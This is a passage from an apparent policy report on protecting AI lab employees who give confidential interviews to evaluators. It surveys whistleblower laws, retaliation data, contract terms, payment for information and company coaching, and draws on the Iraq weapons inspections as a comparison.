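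SB 53, as published on FindLaw, gives employees some useful advantages in court. An employee only has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. A judge can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees. But the state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation, a trivial amount for a large developer.

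A separate federal law, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), shields people from liability under federal and state trade-secret law when they reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This fits a whistleblower much better than a respondent in a routine interview. An engineer who explains how her team trains a model because an examiner asked isn't reporting a suspected violation. The immunity also covers only lawsuits and prosecutions over trade secrets, so it wouldn't stop the company from dismissing her. Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements, or they lose the right to extra damages and legal fees if they sue the employee.

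The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has a broader ban on gagging, Rule 21F-17, which forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the SEC, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. An engineer could report to the SEC under this rule if her company had misled investors about its safety testing. However, the law firm Debevoise notes in *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) that the SEC now puts less emphasis on enforcing the rule. The rule also doesn't cover conversations with anyone outside the SEC.

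Staff who talk to a federal examiner face an extra legal risk, because knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal official is a crime. An engineer who wants to protect a colleague can decline to answer, but shouldn't lie. The interviewer should explain this at the start, even though it will make some respondents want a lawyer.

### Answers to an independent evaluator

SB 53 doesn't include independent evaluators in its list of recipients, so a covered employee dismissed for telling METR about a catastrophic danger would have a much weaker claim than if she had told the attorney general. The company's consent to the interviews gives her some protection, since it can hardly sue her for sharing secrets it told her to share. But that consent may cover only certain topics, and the company can give it without promising not to dismiss her for what she says.

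Illinois may soon offer more protection. Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 with approval from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The whistleblower section in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* closely follows California's. But the same bill also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to ban retaliation against employees who disclose a violation of the new law in good faith, without specifying who must receive the disclosure. On a plain reading, this would cover a disclosure to an evaluator or even a journalist. No court has tested it, and the frontier labs employ most of their researchers outside Illinois.

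Another part of the Illinois Whistleblower Act covers disclosures to a supervisor at an organisation that has a contract with the employer, which might include a team leader at an evaluator. It covers disclosures about dangers even if they break no law. But it seems to apply only if the supervisor makes the employer aware of the disclosure, which a confidential interviewer has promised not to do.

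British law offers a simpler solution, which matters because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The Employment Rights Act protects workers who disclose a danger to anyone's health or safety, even if the danger breaks no law. If an employer authorises a procedure for making disclosures to an outsider, the law treats disclosures made that way as disclosures to the employer. A lab could therefore give its British staff statutory protection by naming the evaluator in its whistleblowing procedure.

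The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive likewise lets a company hire a third party to run its internal reporting channel. It protects contractors, former workers, people who help a whistleblower, and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the Directive to reports of breaches of that Act and has applied since August 2026. The Directive mainly covers breaches of EU law, including conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules, so it would do little for an engineer whose only complaint is that the work is rushed.

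The main laws compare as follows.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | People covered | Worries that break no law | Answers to an independent evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and Labor Code section 1102.5 | In force | Employees | Catastrophic dangers only, and only for covered employees | Not covered |
| New York's RAISE Act and Labor Law section 740 | RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027; section 740 in force | Employees, former employees and many contractors | Substantial and specific dangers to the public | Not covered |
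| Illinois's SB 315 and Whistleblower Act | SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027; Whistleblower Act in force | Employees | Substantial and specific dangers | Possibly covered |
| EU Whistleblower Directive and AI Act Article 87 | In force | Workers, contractors, former staff and helpers | Mostly not covered | Covered if the evaluator runs the company's reporting channel |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US federal) | Bill, not passed | Employees and contractors, current and former | Security lapses, and dangers the company handled badly | Not covered |

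Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiations that weakened it. The act leaves whistleblower protection largely to section 740, an older state law that covers every industry. Section 740 is more generous than SB 53 in one way that matters for interviews, because an employee can report a serious danger even if it threatens only one person.

### Answers to a researcher with no agreement

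An engineer who talks to an academic or a journalist without the company's consent takes the greatest risk. She probably breaches her confidentiality agreement if she reveals anything that isn't public, and the trade-secret immunity doesn't apply because the listener is neither an official nor a lawyer. SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure, even when the danger is imminent, but the EU Directive protects it in some cases, such as when nobody acted on earlier reports or the public is in imminent danger.

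The lab staff who took part in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* could mostly answer without revealing company secrets. Answering questions about a particular test that their lab skipped would put them at much greater risk, and an outside researcher can offer them little protection beyond confidentiality.

### Exit agreements and company policies

Agreements that staff sign when they leave can silence them for years. In May 2024 it emerged that departing OpenAI employees had to sign non-disparagement agreements, which barred them from criticising the company, or lose equity they had already earned. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* reports that researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million. The Information reports that OpenAI has since removed the policy.

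In July 2024, insiders also complained that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements appeared to make staff ask permission before going to regulators. OpenAI said it had never tried to stop such reports, and it published its whistleblowing policy that October. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that reports under the policy went through the company's legal team, which would also defend the company against them. Anthropic later took similar steps, and OpenAI updated its policy.

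In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an AI risk nonprofit, asked companies about their rules on what staff can say. OpenAI said it no longer used non-disparagement clauses except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other. OpenAI and Google DeepMind said their confidentiality clauses could limit public disclosure but not reports to regulators, and Anthropic said it had no clauses that could deter safety disclosures. Ordinary confidentiality duties could still limit what staff say in an interview, because the evaluator conducting it isn't a regulator.

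The survey also asked whether policies protected staff who went to outsiders such as regulators, journalists or civil-society groups after internal channels had failed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all chose the broadest answer, while xAI said it protected only reports to a regulator. But OpenAI added that its policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies that enforce laws, which is much narrower than the answer it chose. Even the broadest answer covers staff whose internal reports have failed, whereas a respondent in a routine interview may never have raised the matter with anyone.

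Company policies can go further than the law. Anthropic and Google DeepMind said theirs covered former employees, contractors, academic partners and people who help whistleblowers. But a company can rewrite its policy, and an employee may find it hard to enforce in court.

### When someone demands the interview notes

An evaluator's promise of confidentiality doesn't bind a court. If users sue a lab over harm from a model, their lawyers can subpoena the evaluator's interview notes during discovery, when each side collects evidence. The lab could do the same in a dispute with a former employee. A judge may narrow the request or keep the notes out of public view, but American law gives evaluators no general right to refuse.

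Boston College's Belfast Project collected interviews with former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland. The interviewers promised to keep the recordings sealed until the speakers died. In 2011 American prosecutors subpoenaed some of the recordings on behalf of British authorities investigating a murder, and the courts made the college hand over part of the collection. The college's contract with the project's director promised secrecy only as far as American law allowed, but the forms the interviewees signed left out that limit.

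If the interviewing body is a government agency, people can also request its records under freedom-of-information laws. Illinois's SB 315 exempts auditors' notes that reach the state and is meant to exempt employees' reports too, but the exemption for employees' reports refers to section 30 of the Act, while the whistleblower rules are in section 20. A court would probably treat this as a drafting mistake, but lawmakers should correct it before anyone relies on the exemption. Even then, an exemption from public requests doesn't necessarily stop a subpoena.

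Having a company lawyer in the room defeats the purpose of a confidential interview, because the lawyer represents the company and can tell managers what the employee says. The lawyer may say they are there to protect trade secrets or to help the employee, but an employee who wants legal advice needs her own lawyer. The same problem arises if the company's lawyers question her afterwards.

Interviewers may also have reasons to pass information on. American law doesn't generally require private citizens to report crimes they hear about, though a government examiner may have to follow agency rules on referring crimes to prosecutors. SB 53 and SB 315 put the duty to report critical safety incidents on the developer. An interviewer who tells the company about such an incident could start the deadline for reporting it, which is 15 days in California and 72 hours in Illinois. Managers would then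 have good reason to question everyone who might know about the incident, including the person who told the interviewer.

Medical researchers have better protection. In the United States, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) gives certificates of confidentiality to studies that collect sensitive information about identifiable people. Researchers with a certificate must not reveal a participant's identity or answers in a court case without that person's consent. There are exceptions, such as laws that require doctors to report infectious diseases. NIH issues certificates automatically for research it funds, and other researchers can apply if their work is related to health. A study of stress among AI safety staff might qualify, but a programme that checks whether a lab follows its safety rules probably wouldn't. A certificate also wouldn't stop a company from dismissing someone over an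 answer it had learned of in some other way.

### Terms for the contract

A good contract between the company and the interviewing body could close many of these gaps. In plain words, it might say:

- Employees may discuss any safety matter with the interviewing body. Nothing they tell it breaches a confidentiality or non-disparagement agreement, even if it goes beyond the planned topics. The interviewing body must protect the company's secrets.
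- The interviewing body is an authorised recipient of reports under the company's whistleblowing policy.
- The company will not dismiss, demote or transfer anyone, cut their pay, cancel or delay their equity, or damage their references because of anything they said or because the company suspects they said it. The same applies to contractors, former employees and anyone who declines an interview.
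- If the company takes such a step within 90 days of learning or suspecting what someone said, it must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it had another reason.
- The company will not try to find out who said what. It will not send lawyers or managers to interviews, question staff about them, search messages for clues, or demand the interviewing body's notes in a lawsuit.
- If anyone else demands the notes, the interviewing body will tell the people affected as soon as the law allows, contest the demand at the company's expense, and hand over no more than a court orders.
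- Respondents may obtain a dated record of what they said, to use in a claim against the company.
- The interviewing body may warn the authorities about an imminent danger to life without the company's permission.
- Employees may enforce these terms themselves, and the company will pay their legal costs if they win. The terms continue to protect past respondents after the contract ends.

The first term requires the biggest concession from the company, because an engineer could reveal a valuable training method while complaining about something else. But if the contract covered only planned topics, the engineer would have to judge mid-sentence whether an answer was still in scope. Giving the interviewing body the duty of secrecy means the engineer doesn't have to make that judgment.

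The 90-day rule adapts a proposal in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis published by the AI Whistleblower Initiative. In that proposal, the period starts when someone makes a disclosure. With quarterly interviews, that could give everyone on a safety team almost permanent protection from dismissal, which no company would accept. Starting the period when the company learns or suspects what someone said avoids this, though it may be hard to show when that happened.

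The dated record helps with a conflict between secrecy and legal protection. To win a retaliation claim, an employee usually has to show that she spoke and that the company knew or suspected it. The better the interviewing body hides her identity, the harder that is to prove. Without the record, the body's promise of secrecy could help the company. But respondents shouldn't keep the record on a company laptop, and many would be safer leaving it with the interviewing body until they need it.

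The interviewing body can also promise to destroy names on a fixed schedule, but it must stop destroying them once it expects a lawsuit or investigation. Destroying evidence at that point could be a crime.

### What only a statute can fix

A contract binds only those who sign it, so prosecutors, Congress and people suing the company could still demand the interview notes. Only a statute can protect interviewers from those demands with something like a certificate of confidentiality. A contract also can't stop other companies from quietly refusing to hire a respondent.

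Foreign staff also need help from the law. An engineer on an H-1B work visa normally has up to 60 days after losing her job to find a new sponsor, change her immigration status or leave the United States. A company could promise to keep her on the payroll during a dispute, but it can't change immigration rules.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill some of these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. It was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would ban blacklisting as well as dismissal, and workers could not sign away these rights in a contract. A worker who won a case would get the job back, twice the lost pay and compensation for other losses.

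The bill is also better suited to near misses than SB 53. It protects reports of any security lapse that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system, even if the lapse broke no law and led to no theft. For other dangers, it protects a worker only for reporting a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the words about responding, because a company could cite even a feeble response as a defence. They also want the law to cover equity and visa status explicitly, and to allow fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, the maximum fine would be $5 million, which is 500 times California's maximum.

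Even this bill wouldn't protect an engineer who talked only to an independent evaluator, since it covers disclosures to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and people inside the company. The evaluator's staff would also lack protection against the lab, because they don't work for it. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone a company has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. That would protect evaluators who speak up, but Congress would still have to add evaluators to the list of recipients to protect the engineers who confide in them. California could make the same change to SB 53 by adding a few words.

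Congress could avoid part of the problem by making the interviewers federal officials. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, November 2026) announced plans for a SAFE AI Act that would let states keep stricter rules. The announcement doesn't mention whistleblowers, but Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reported that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Section 1102.5 would then protect California staff who told those evaluators about an illegal act, because it already covers reports to government agencies. An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, includes whistleblower protections but would restrict state AI laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Depending on the final wording, staff could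 gain federal whistleblower protection but lose protection under state law.

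## Retaliation and what whistleblower data show about it

Staff need these legal protections more if employers often punish people who speak up. Nobody has measured how often this happens with confidential interviews, so the nearest evidence comes from whistleblowers. They usually take a bigger risk than interviewees because they accuse someone and often give their names. Whistleblower data also show how much outsiders would miss without insiders' reports.

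### What insiders' reports are worth

Every two years the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) asks its members about frauds they have investigated. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases in which employees, managers or owners defrauded the organisation they worked for. Tips exposed 43% of them, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so employee tips exposed roughly a quarter of the frauds. The typical fraud had lasted 12 months when it was exposed.

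The sample consists of cases that members chose to submit, and it can't include frauds that nobody noticed. Stolen money also leaves a gap in the accounts that auditors may find. A safety test that a lab stopped early may leave no similar trace, so insiders could matter more for detecting problems at AI labs than these figures suggest.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) looked at bigger cases in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*. They started with shareholder lawsuits against large American companies between 1996 and 2004, removed those that looked frivolous, and read about 800 news articles on each of the remaining 216 to find who first exposed the alleged fraud. Employees exposed 17%, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. The method probably undercounts employees, since some journalists who got the credit may have had a secret tip from an employee. The sample also leaves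 out frauds that companies caught early and those nobody caught.

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, reports 65 awards worth more than $158 million in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, up from 48 awards worth about $60 million the year before. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counted about 27,000 tips, but about 12,000 of them came from two people. The report gave no figure for insiders. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) found that insiders made up 62% of award recipients. Their share of all tips could be quite different, because awards go only to people whose tips led to large penalties.

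Most employees who report something tell their own company. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American public companies. Companies whose staff used the systems more actively faced fewer lawsuits (Ethical Systems, *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*). Welch adds in NAVEX's *The value of whistleblowing and hotline reporting* that they also had fewer whistleblowers going to regulators. NAVEX sells these reporting systems and supplied the data, and well-run companies may have both busier hotlines and fewer lawsuits. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a rise in complaints as proof that a company is getting worse.

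Whistleblower data also help in interpreting a lack of reports. NAVEX's *2026 Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports from organisations with about 77 million employees, or roughly three per 100 employees. At that rate, a company with 1,500 staff would receive about 46 reports. If a lab of that size received only two, interviewers should ask staff whether they trust the reporting channel.

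### How often whistleblowers report retaliation

Estimates of retaliation range from about a fifth of people who report wrongdoing to about four fifths, mainly because researchers have counted different groups.

| Group | Share reporting retaliation | People the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| US workers who reported wrongdoing, in a 2011 survey | 22% | Witnesses who kept quiet |
| Employees who exposed large corporate frauds and gave their names, 1996 to 2004 | 82% | Employees who stayed anonymous |
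| Employees who sued companies for defrauding the government, 1994 to 2012 | 79% | Employees who never sued, perhaps because the company fixed the problem |

In the National Business Ethics Survey, which the CFA Institute summarised, about 65 of every 100 workers who saw wrongdoing reported it, including people who had mentioned something minor to a supervisor. About 14 of those 65 said they suffered retaliation. Another 16 of the 100 kept quiet and gave fear of retaliation as a reason. If lab staff resemble other workers, a programme that made them feel safe could therefore hear from many people who now say nothing.

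The second figure, from Dyck and colleagues, is the share of named employees who said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) point out in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* that the figure is based on only 17 people.

Their own study, the source of the third figure, used lawsuits under the False Claims Act. This American law lets private citizens sue companies for cheating the government and keep a share of the money recovered. More than a third of the employees said the company had fired them, about 16% described harassment and 10% threats. These are allegations, and someone suing a former employer has good reason to describe a dismissal as retaliation. Companies also sometimes dismiss a poor performer who happens to have complained. Other retaliation may go unreported, because an engineer who stops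 getting interesting projects may never learn why.

Dey and colleagues also compared whistleblowers with coworkers of the same sex and similar age who had held similar jobs. The whistleblowers' incomes were about 7 to 9% lower one, five and ten years after the lawsuit. However, the researchers inferred income from the neighbourhood where each person lived, so someone who lost a salary but kept the house would seem to have lost nothing. They also found career histories for 89 whistleblowers on a professional networking site. These people took about a year to find new work, and 52% of them moved to a job that was as good or better. This sample probably underrepresents people whose careers collapsed, because they are less likely to keep such a profile up to date.

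A respondent in a confidential interview should face less risk than any of these groups, because the employer first has to find out what he or she said. Suppose there is a 10% chance of that. If the company then retaliates 22% of the time, the respondent's overall risk is about 2%; at 79%, it is about 8%. The 10% is a guess, but the chance of discovery is the factor the interviewing body can do most to reduce.

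### Speaking up at AI companies

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. The letter argued that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal acts and so miss many AI risks. It asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that bar criticism about risks, to support open criticism, and not to retaliate against staff who go public after other routes fail. It also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, which could be an interviewing body. OpenAI replied that it valued rigorous debate and already had an anonymous hotline.

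The best-known dismissals are hard to classify because the two sides disagree about the reason. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He says he had sent board members a memo warning that the company's security was too weak, received a reprimand for it, and later heard that it was part of the reason for his dismissal. OpenAI has said the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure, and accused him of leaking information. He says he had shared a document with three outside researchers for comments, after checking it for anything sensitive.

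Nathan Labenz, who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, says in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, that he lost his place in the testing programme after taking his concerns to OpenAI's board. He thought the programme was too small and the safety measures ineffective, and he consulted friends who work on AI safety before telling the board.

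In both cases the person had talked to outsiders, which gave the company a possible reason other than the complaint. If the company had agreed to the interviews, talking to the interviewer wouldn't give it that reason, though it could still have many others. The two sides may also disagree about whether the person was dismissed at all. After Google told Timnit Gebru in 2020 to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models, she said the company had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

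A few famous disputes can't show how common retaliation is, and no survey has yet done so. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI company insiders, has been running an anonymous survey with Coventry University. Staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta can answer questions about what stops people from speaking up and how companies handle concerns. As of June 2026, AIWI had promised a report but hadn't posted results on the survey's page.

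The survey also shows how hard it is to check anonymous answers. AIWI promises not to collect metadata, but plans to screen out impostors by monitoring metadata on how people complete the survey. There may be an innocent explanation for this discrepancy, but engineers at a frontier lab are likely to notice it. An interviewing body that has met its respondents doesn't need to screen for impostors this way.

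Labenz describes earlier AIWI results in which most of the lab insiders surveyed didn't know whether their company had a whistleblowing policy, and more than 90% couldn't name an organisation that supports whistleblowers. None was confident that regulators would understand a concern and act on it effectively. People who answer a whistleblowing charity's survey may be unusually worried, and the unanimous answer suggests the sample was small. But roughly half also doubted they could tell whether something they had seen was serious, and scheduled interviews would spare them that judgment.

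### Why remedies come late

Retaliation tends to start quickly. In a global survey described in National Law Review's *Ethics Survey Underscores Challenges that Corporate Whistleblowers Face*, 72% of employees who had experienced retaliation said it began within three weeks of their first report.

Legal remedies are much slower. An employee of a listed American company who suffers retaliation for reporting fraud against shareholders first complains to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, part of the Labor Department. In early 2020 the agency took an average of 279 days to close a whistleblower investigation, according to the department's inspector general. Employees who have no final decision after 180 days can go to a federal court, which considers the case from the beginning. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would create much the same process.

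The legal scholar Richard Moberly examined the first three years of these complaints and found that employees won 3.6% of the agency's initial decisions and 6.5% of the appeals that followed. Those rates leave out settlements, and some of the complaints were presumably weak. The SEC can also bring its own retaliation cases, but it brought only five between 2011 and September 2024.

Delay is especially costly for lab staff because much of their pay is in equity that they receive gradually. AIWI's *INSIDE AI #16* cites projections that OpenAI's stock-based pay reached $4.4 billion in 2024, more than its revenue. An engineer with a $2 million grant that vests evenly over four years would lose $1.5 million if the company dismissed her after one year. A court might order compensation two years later, but she would have to pay her lawyer in the meantime and argue about what the shares would have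 been worth. An engineer on a work visa might have to leave the country long before the court ruled.

The job market is also small. About 35% of the whistleblowers whose careers Dey and colleagues traced changed industry in their next job. Someone who trains frontier models can do that work at only a few companies, whose managers often know each other. But those companies compete fiercely for well-known researchers, who may find new jobs in days. A contractor or junior evaluator has far fewer options.

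### Protecting respondents during the programme

Besides interviewing whole teams to give respondents cover, the interviewing body should watch what happens to them afterwards.

Before the first interview, the interviewing body would ask each respondent for their role, manager, pay, unvested equity and latest performance rating, and whether they depend on a work visa. It would store the answers separately from the interview notes. It would ask again about a month later, since retaliation often comes quickly, and then every quarter for two years, even if the person had left. Respondents should supply this information themselves, because if the interviewers asked the company for one engineer's file, managers would learn whom they were worried about. For a comparison group, the interviewing body can ask the company for figures on pay, promotions and departures across whole departments.

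A respondent who suspects retaliation needs an answer within weeks. The company could agree in advance to let an outside arbitrator order it, within five working days, to suspend a dismissal and maintain the person's equity and visa sponsorship. The arbitrator would then decide the case within 30 days. Companies will worry that staff facing an ordinary dismissal would file complaints to delay it, so the arbitrator should be able to reject a weak complaint at once. A respondent who complains also reveals to the company that they think they said something damaging, so some people will prefer to find another job.

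Staff may want a lawyer's advice before choosing. The company could pay a fixed sum each year into a legal fund run by an outside trustee, so that no invoice reveals who asked for help. AIWI already puts AI insiders in touch with lawyers who work for free and can sometimes help find money for legal costs.

### Why 60 respondents are too few

With 60 respondents, checking their careers would reveal retaliation for candour only if a company retaliated on a large scale.

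Suppose 15% of staff leave in a normal year. Among 60 respondents, nine would leave on average, but chance alone often produces six or twelve. The interviewing body might decide to raise the alarm at 15 or more departures, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time. If the company forced out three respondents because of what they said, and the other 57 left at the normal rate, the total would reach 15 only about 14% of the time, so the retaliation would probably go undetected. If the company doubled the departure rate of all 60, the total would reach 15 more than 80% of the time, but a sensible manager would avoid such obvious retaliation.

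Pay has the same problem. If equity grants for similar jobs typically differ by 30% from the average, the average for 60 people has a standard error of about 4%. Halving the grants of three of them would lower the average by only 2.5%. Dey and colleagues found an income gap of 7 to 9% using data on up to 1,168 whistleblowers. All of those whistleblowers had accused their company of something, whereas most of the 60 respondents would have told the interviewer nothing that could annoy their employer.

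Interviewing a large share of staff helps protect respondents, but it leaves few uninterviewed colleagues to compare them with when checking for retaliation. If interviewers draw 60 people at random each quarter from a 150-person group, only about 19 will not have been interviewed after a year. The interviewing body would have to compare respondents with staff in other departments, whose pay and turnover may differ for reasons unrelated to retaliation.

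The interviewing body could detect retaliation better by looking only at people who revealed something damaging. If three of five such people left within a year, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because at a 15% departure rate that happens less than 3% of the time. The body must list the five before it knows what happened to them, or it will be tempted to add names that fit. It also couldn't publish the result without making those people easier to identify. And people who see serious problems at work may leave in disgust, so three departures justify a private conversation with each person who left but don't prove retaliation.

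Combining the figures from several companies and years could show whether labs in general punish respondents, though not whether a particular lab did. With 1,200 respondents, a rise in departures from 15% to 18% would probably be detectable.

### Whether to pay for information

Rewards seem to lead employees to disclose more. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the government's money, but only 14% in other industries. Healthcare differs in other ways, but the gap remained after they adjusted for some of them.

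Dey and colleagues have stronger evidence, because they studied appeals court rulings that made rewards more generous in only some parts of the United States. Courts in the affected areas received 6.9% more whistleblower lawsuits. The government investigated these cases for longer and more of them ended in settlements, so the extra cases don't seem to have been mostly baseless. Employees were also no less likely to have told their company first.

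But those rewards are a share of money the government recovers, and most of what an interviewer hears will never lead to a fine. The interviewing body would have to set its own price for a report of a near miss or a doubt about a safeguard. Respondents might then exaggerate, or hold something back until it was worth more. The SEC cut eight awards in fiscal year 2025 because the whistleblowers had waited too long to report. A payment also leaves a bank record that could identify the source, and few companies would agree to interviews that paid staff to reveal company secrets.

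The rewards would probably be too small to matter anyway. The expected reward in Dey's study was about $140,000, nearly three years' pay for an ordinary employee but less than a tenth of the $1.5 million the engineer in the example could lose. Rewards are also unpredictable. Whistleblowers Blog's *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reported that the SEC denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal year 2026. The SEC made its 65 awards later in the year.

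An interview programme would do better to insure respondents against loss. The legal fund could also replace lost salary and equity when the arbitrator finds retaliation, and nobody would earn anything by making up a story. If a respondent has a 5% chance of losing $1.5 million, covering that risk costs $75,000 on average. A government could still offer rewards for reporting illegal acts, as long as it kept them separate from the interviews.

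An interview could make someone ineligible for a whistleblower reward. The SEC does not pay people for information they submit after the SEC or certain other authorities have asked them about the same subject. An engineer who knew that her company had misled investors about its safety tests might lose her claim if a government examiner asked her about those tests before she filed a tip. Examiners should warn respondents about this when they schedule the interview, so that anyone affected has time to see a lawyer and file first.

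## How companies can influence the interviews and the interviewers

A company can make staff interviews worthless without punishing anyone for speaking. It can prepare employees' answers beforehand. Over time, the interviewers may also come to see things the company's way, especially if they rely on it for access or hope to work there.

### Preparing staff for an interview

Some preparation is legitimate. Homewood and colleagues want managers to tell staff about their legal duties and what they should share with reviewers. Preparation becomes coaching when someone tells staff what to answer, but the boundary is unclear. Lawyers routinely advise witnesses to answer only the question asked and not to guess, and a company could give its staff the same advice in good faith. The advice is sensible for someone facing cross-examination, but at a frontier lab it would keep staff from sharing the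 forecasts and half-formed doubts that interviewers most want to hear.

A company could also circulate suggested answers, which is easier when interviewers ask the same questions every quarter. It could nominate articulate, loyal employees as guides and fill the interviewers' days with them. Or it could ask for a manager or company lawyer to sit in on the interviews.

Charnock and colleagues warn that sensitive discussions may move elsewhere. This can happen without anyone ordering it. An engineer who sees an evaluator's name in a chat channel may call a colleague instead of posting. Interviewers could compare the number of messages in a safety channel before and after they joined it, and ask respondents where their team last argued about a release. If the answer is usually a call that nobody took notes on, the written record is missing much of the discussion.

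### Iraqi scientists and their minders

The best-known dispute about who may sit in on an interview took place in Iraq, where UN inspectors returned in November 2002 to check for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In the 1990s, Iraqi officials had attended interviews, interrupted them and clearly intimidated some interviewees. Security Council Resolution 1441 therefore gave inspectors the right to question anyone in private, wherever the inspectors chose. They could also take interviewees abroad for questioning, along with their families.

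Iraq still had some control over which people the inspectors knew to ask for. Hans Blix, who led the inspectors responsible for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, told the Security Council on 27 January 2003 that Iraq had named about 400 people connected with its programmes for these weapons. Inspectors in the 1990s had interviewed or identified more than 3,500. Iraq later added about 80 names.

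By then, Blix's team had asked 11 people for private interviews in Baghdad. All would talk only at the offices of Iraq's monitoring directorate or with an Iraqi official present. Blix suggested that they might want proof that they had said nothing the authorities would dislike. Iraq promised to encourage people to accept private interviews, but few accepted until the threat of war grew. By 7 March, the team had asked 38 people and 10 had accepted its terms, seven of them in the previous week.

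The International Atomic Energy Agency, which handled the nuclear questions, had a similar problem. Its first private interviewees insisted on taping the conversations and keeping the tapes. Although no minder was in the room, an official could ask for the tapes afterwards.

The American government pressed for interviews abroad, where scientists might speak freely. Blix was wary and said that his inspectors would not abduct anyone or act as a defection agency. Scientists could have taken their immediate families with them, but other relatives would have stayed in Iraq. They also knew about Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes. He fled to Jordan in 1995 and talked to UN inspectors. Gunmen killed him within days of his return to Iraq the next year. On 7 March, Blix said he would soon request interviews abroad, but the inspectors left Iraq on 18 March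 without holding any, and the invasion began shortly afterwards.

### What the inquiries later found

The scientists who denied that Iraq had stockpiles were telling the truth. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme. But not everyone had been open with the inspectors. The survey group found small laboratories that Iraq's intelligence service had never declared, and the scientist Mahdi Obeidi had kept centrifuge parts and documents buried in his garden for 12 years.

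Interviewing Iraqis abroad didn't guarantee the truth either. Kamel correctly told the inspectors in Jordan that Iraq had destroyed its weapons. But an Iraqi engineer known as Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany, described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. American intelligence relied on him heavily, and a presidential commission concluded in 2005 that he had invented the laboratories. Even without a minder, he had a reason to tell his hosts something valuable. An interviewing body that offered lab staff rewards or a way out of a bad job might have the same problem.

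With a minder present, scientists would have denied having weapons whether or not the weapons existed, so even true denials were useless as evidence. A lab with nothing to hide should therefore want its managers and lawyers kept out of the interviews, because otherwise its employees can't vouch for it convincingly.

The inspectors did make progress when they could compare answers with other evidence. American officials suspected that Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for nuclear centrifuges. The agency compared interviews with design documents, purchase records, committee minutes and samples, and concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets. The survey group later agreed.

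A right to private interviews also wasn't enough when each scientist had to choose to use it. A scientist who refused a minder could look disloyal, and so could an engineer who asked a company lawyer to leave. If a contract keeps company representatives out of every interview, respondents don't have to ask.

### Signs of coaching

Interviewers can test for coaching without accusing anyone. Each sign in the table also has an innocent explanation.

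| Sign | How to test it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| People on different teams use the same unusual phrase | Ask each to explain it in other words and give a recent example | It comes from a training course |
| A confident account of a test becomes vague on small details | Ask who else was there and what they did next, or ask for a sketch of the approval steps | The test was months ago |
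| The respondent answers a broader question than the one asked | Repeat the question, then ask about one specific case | The respondent misunderstood |
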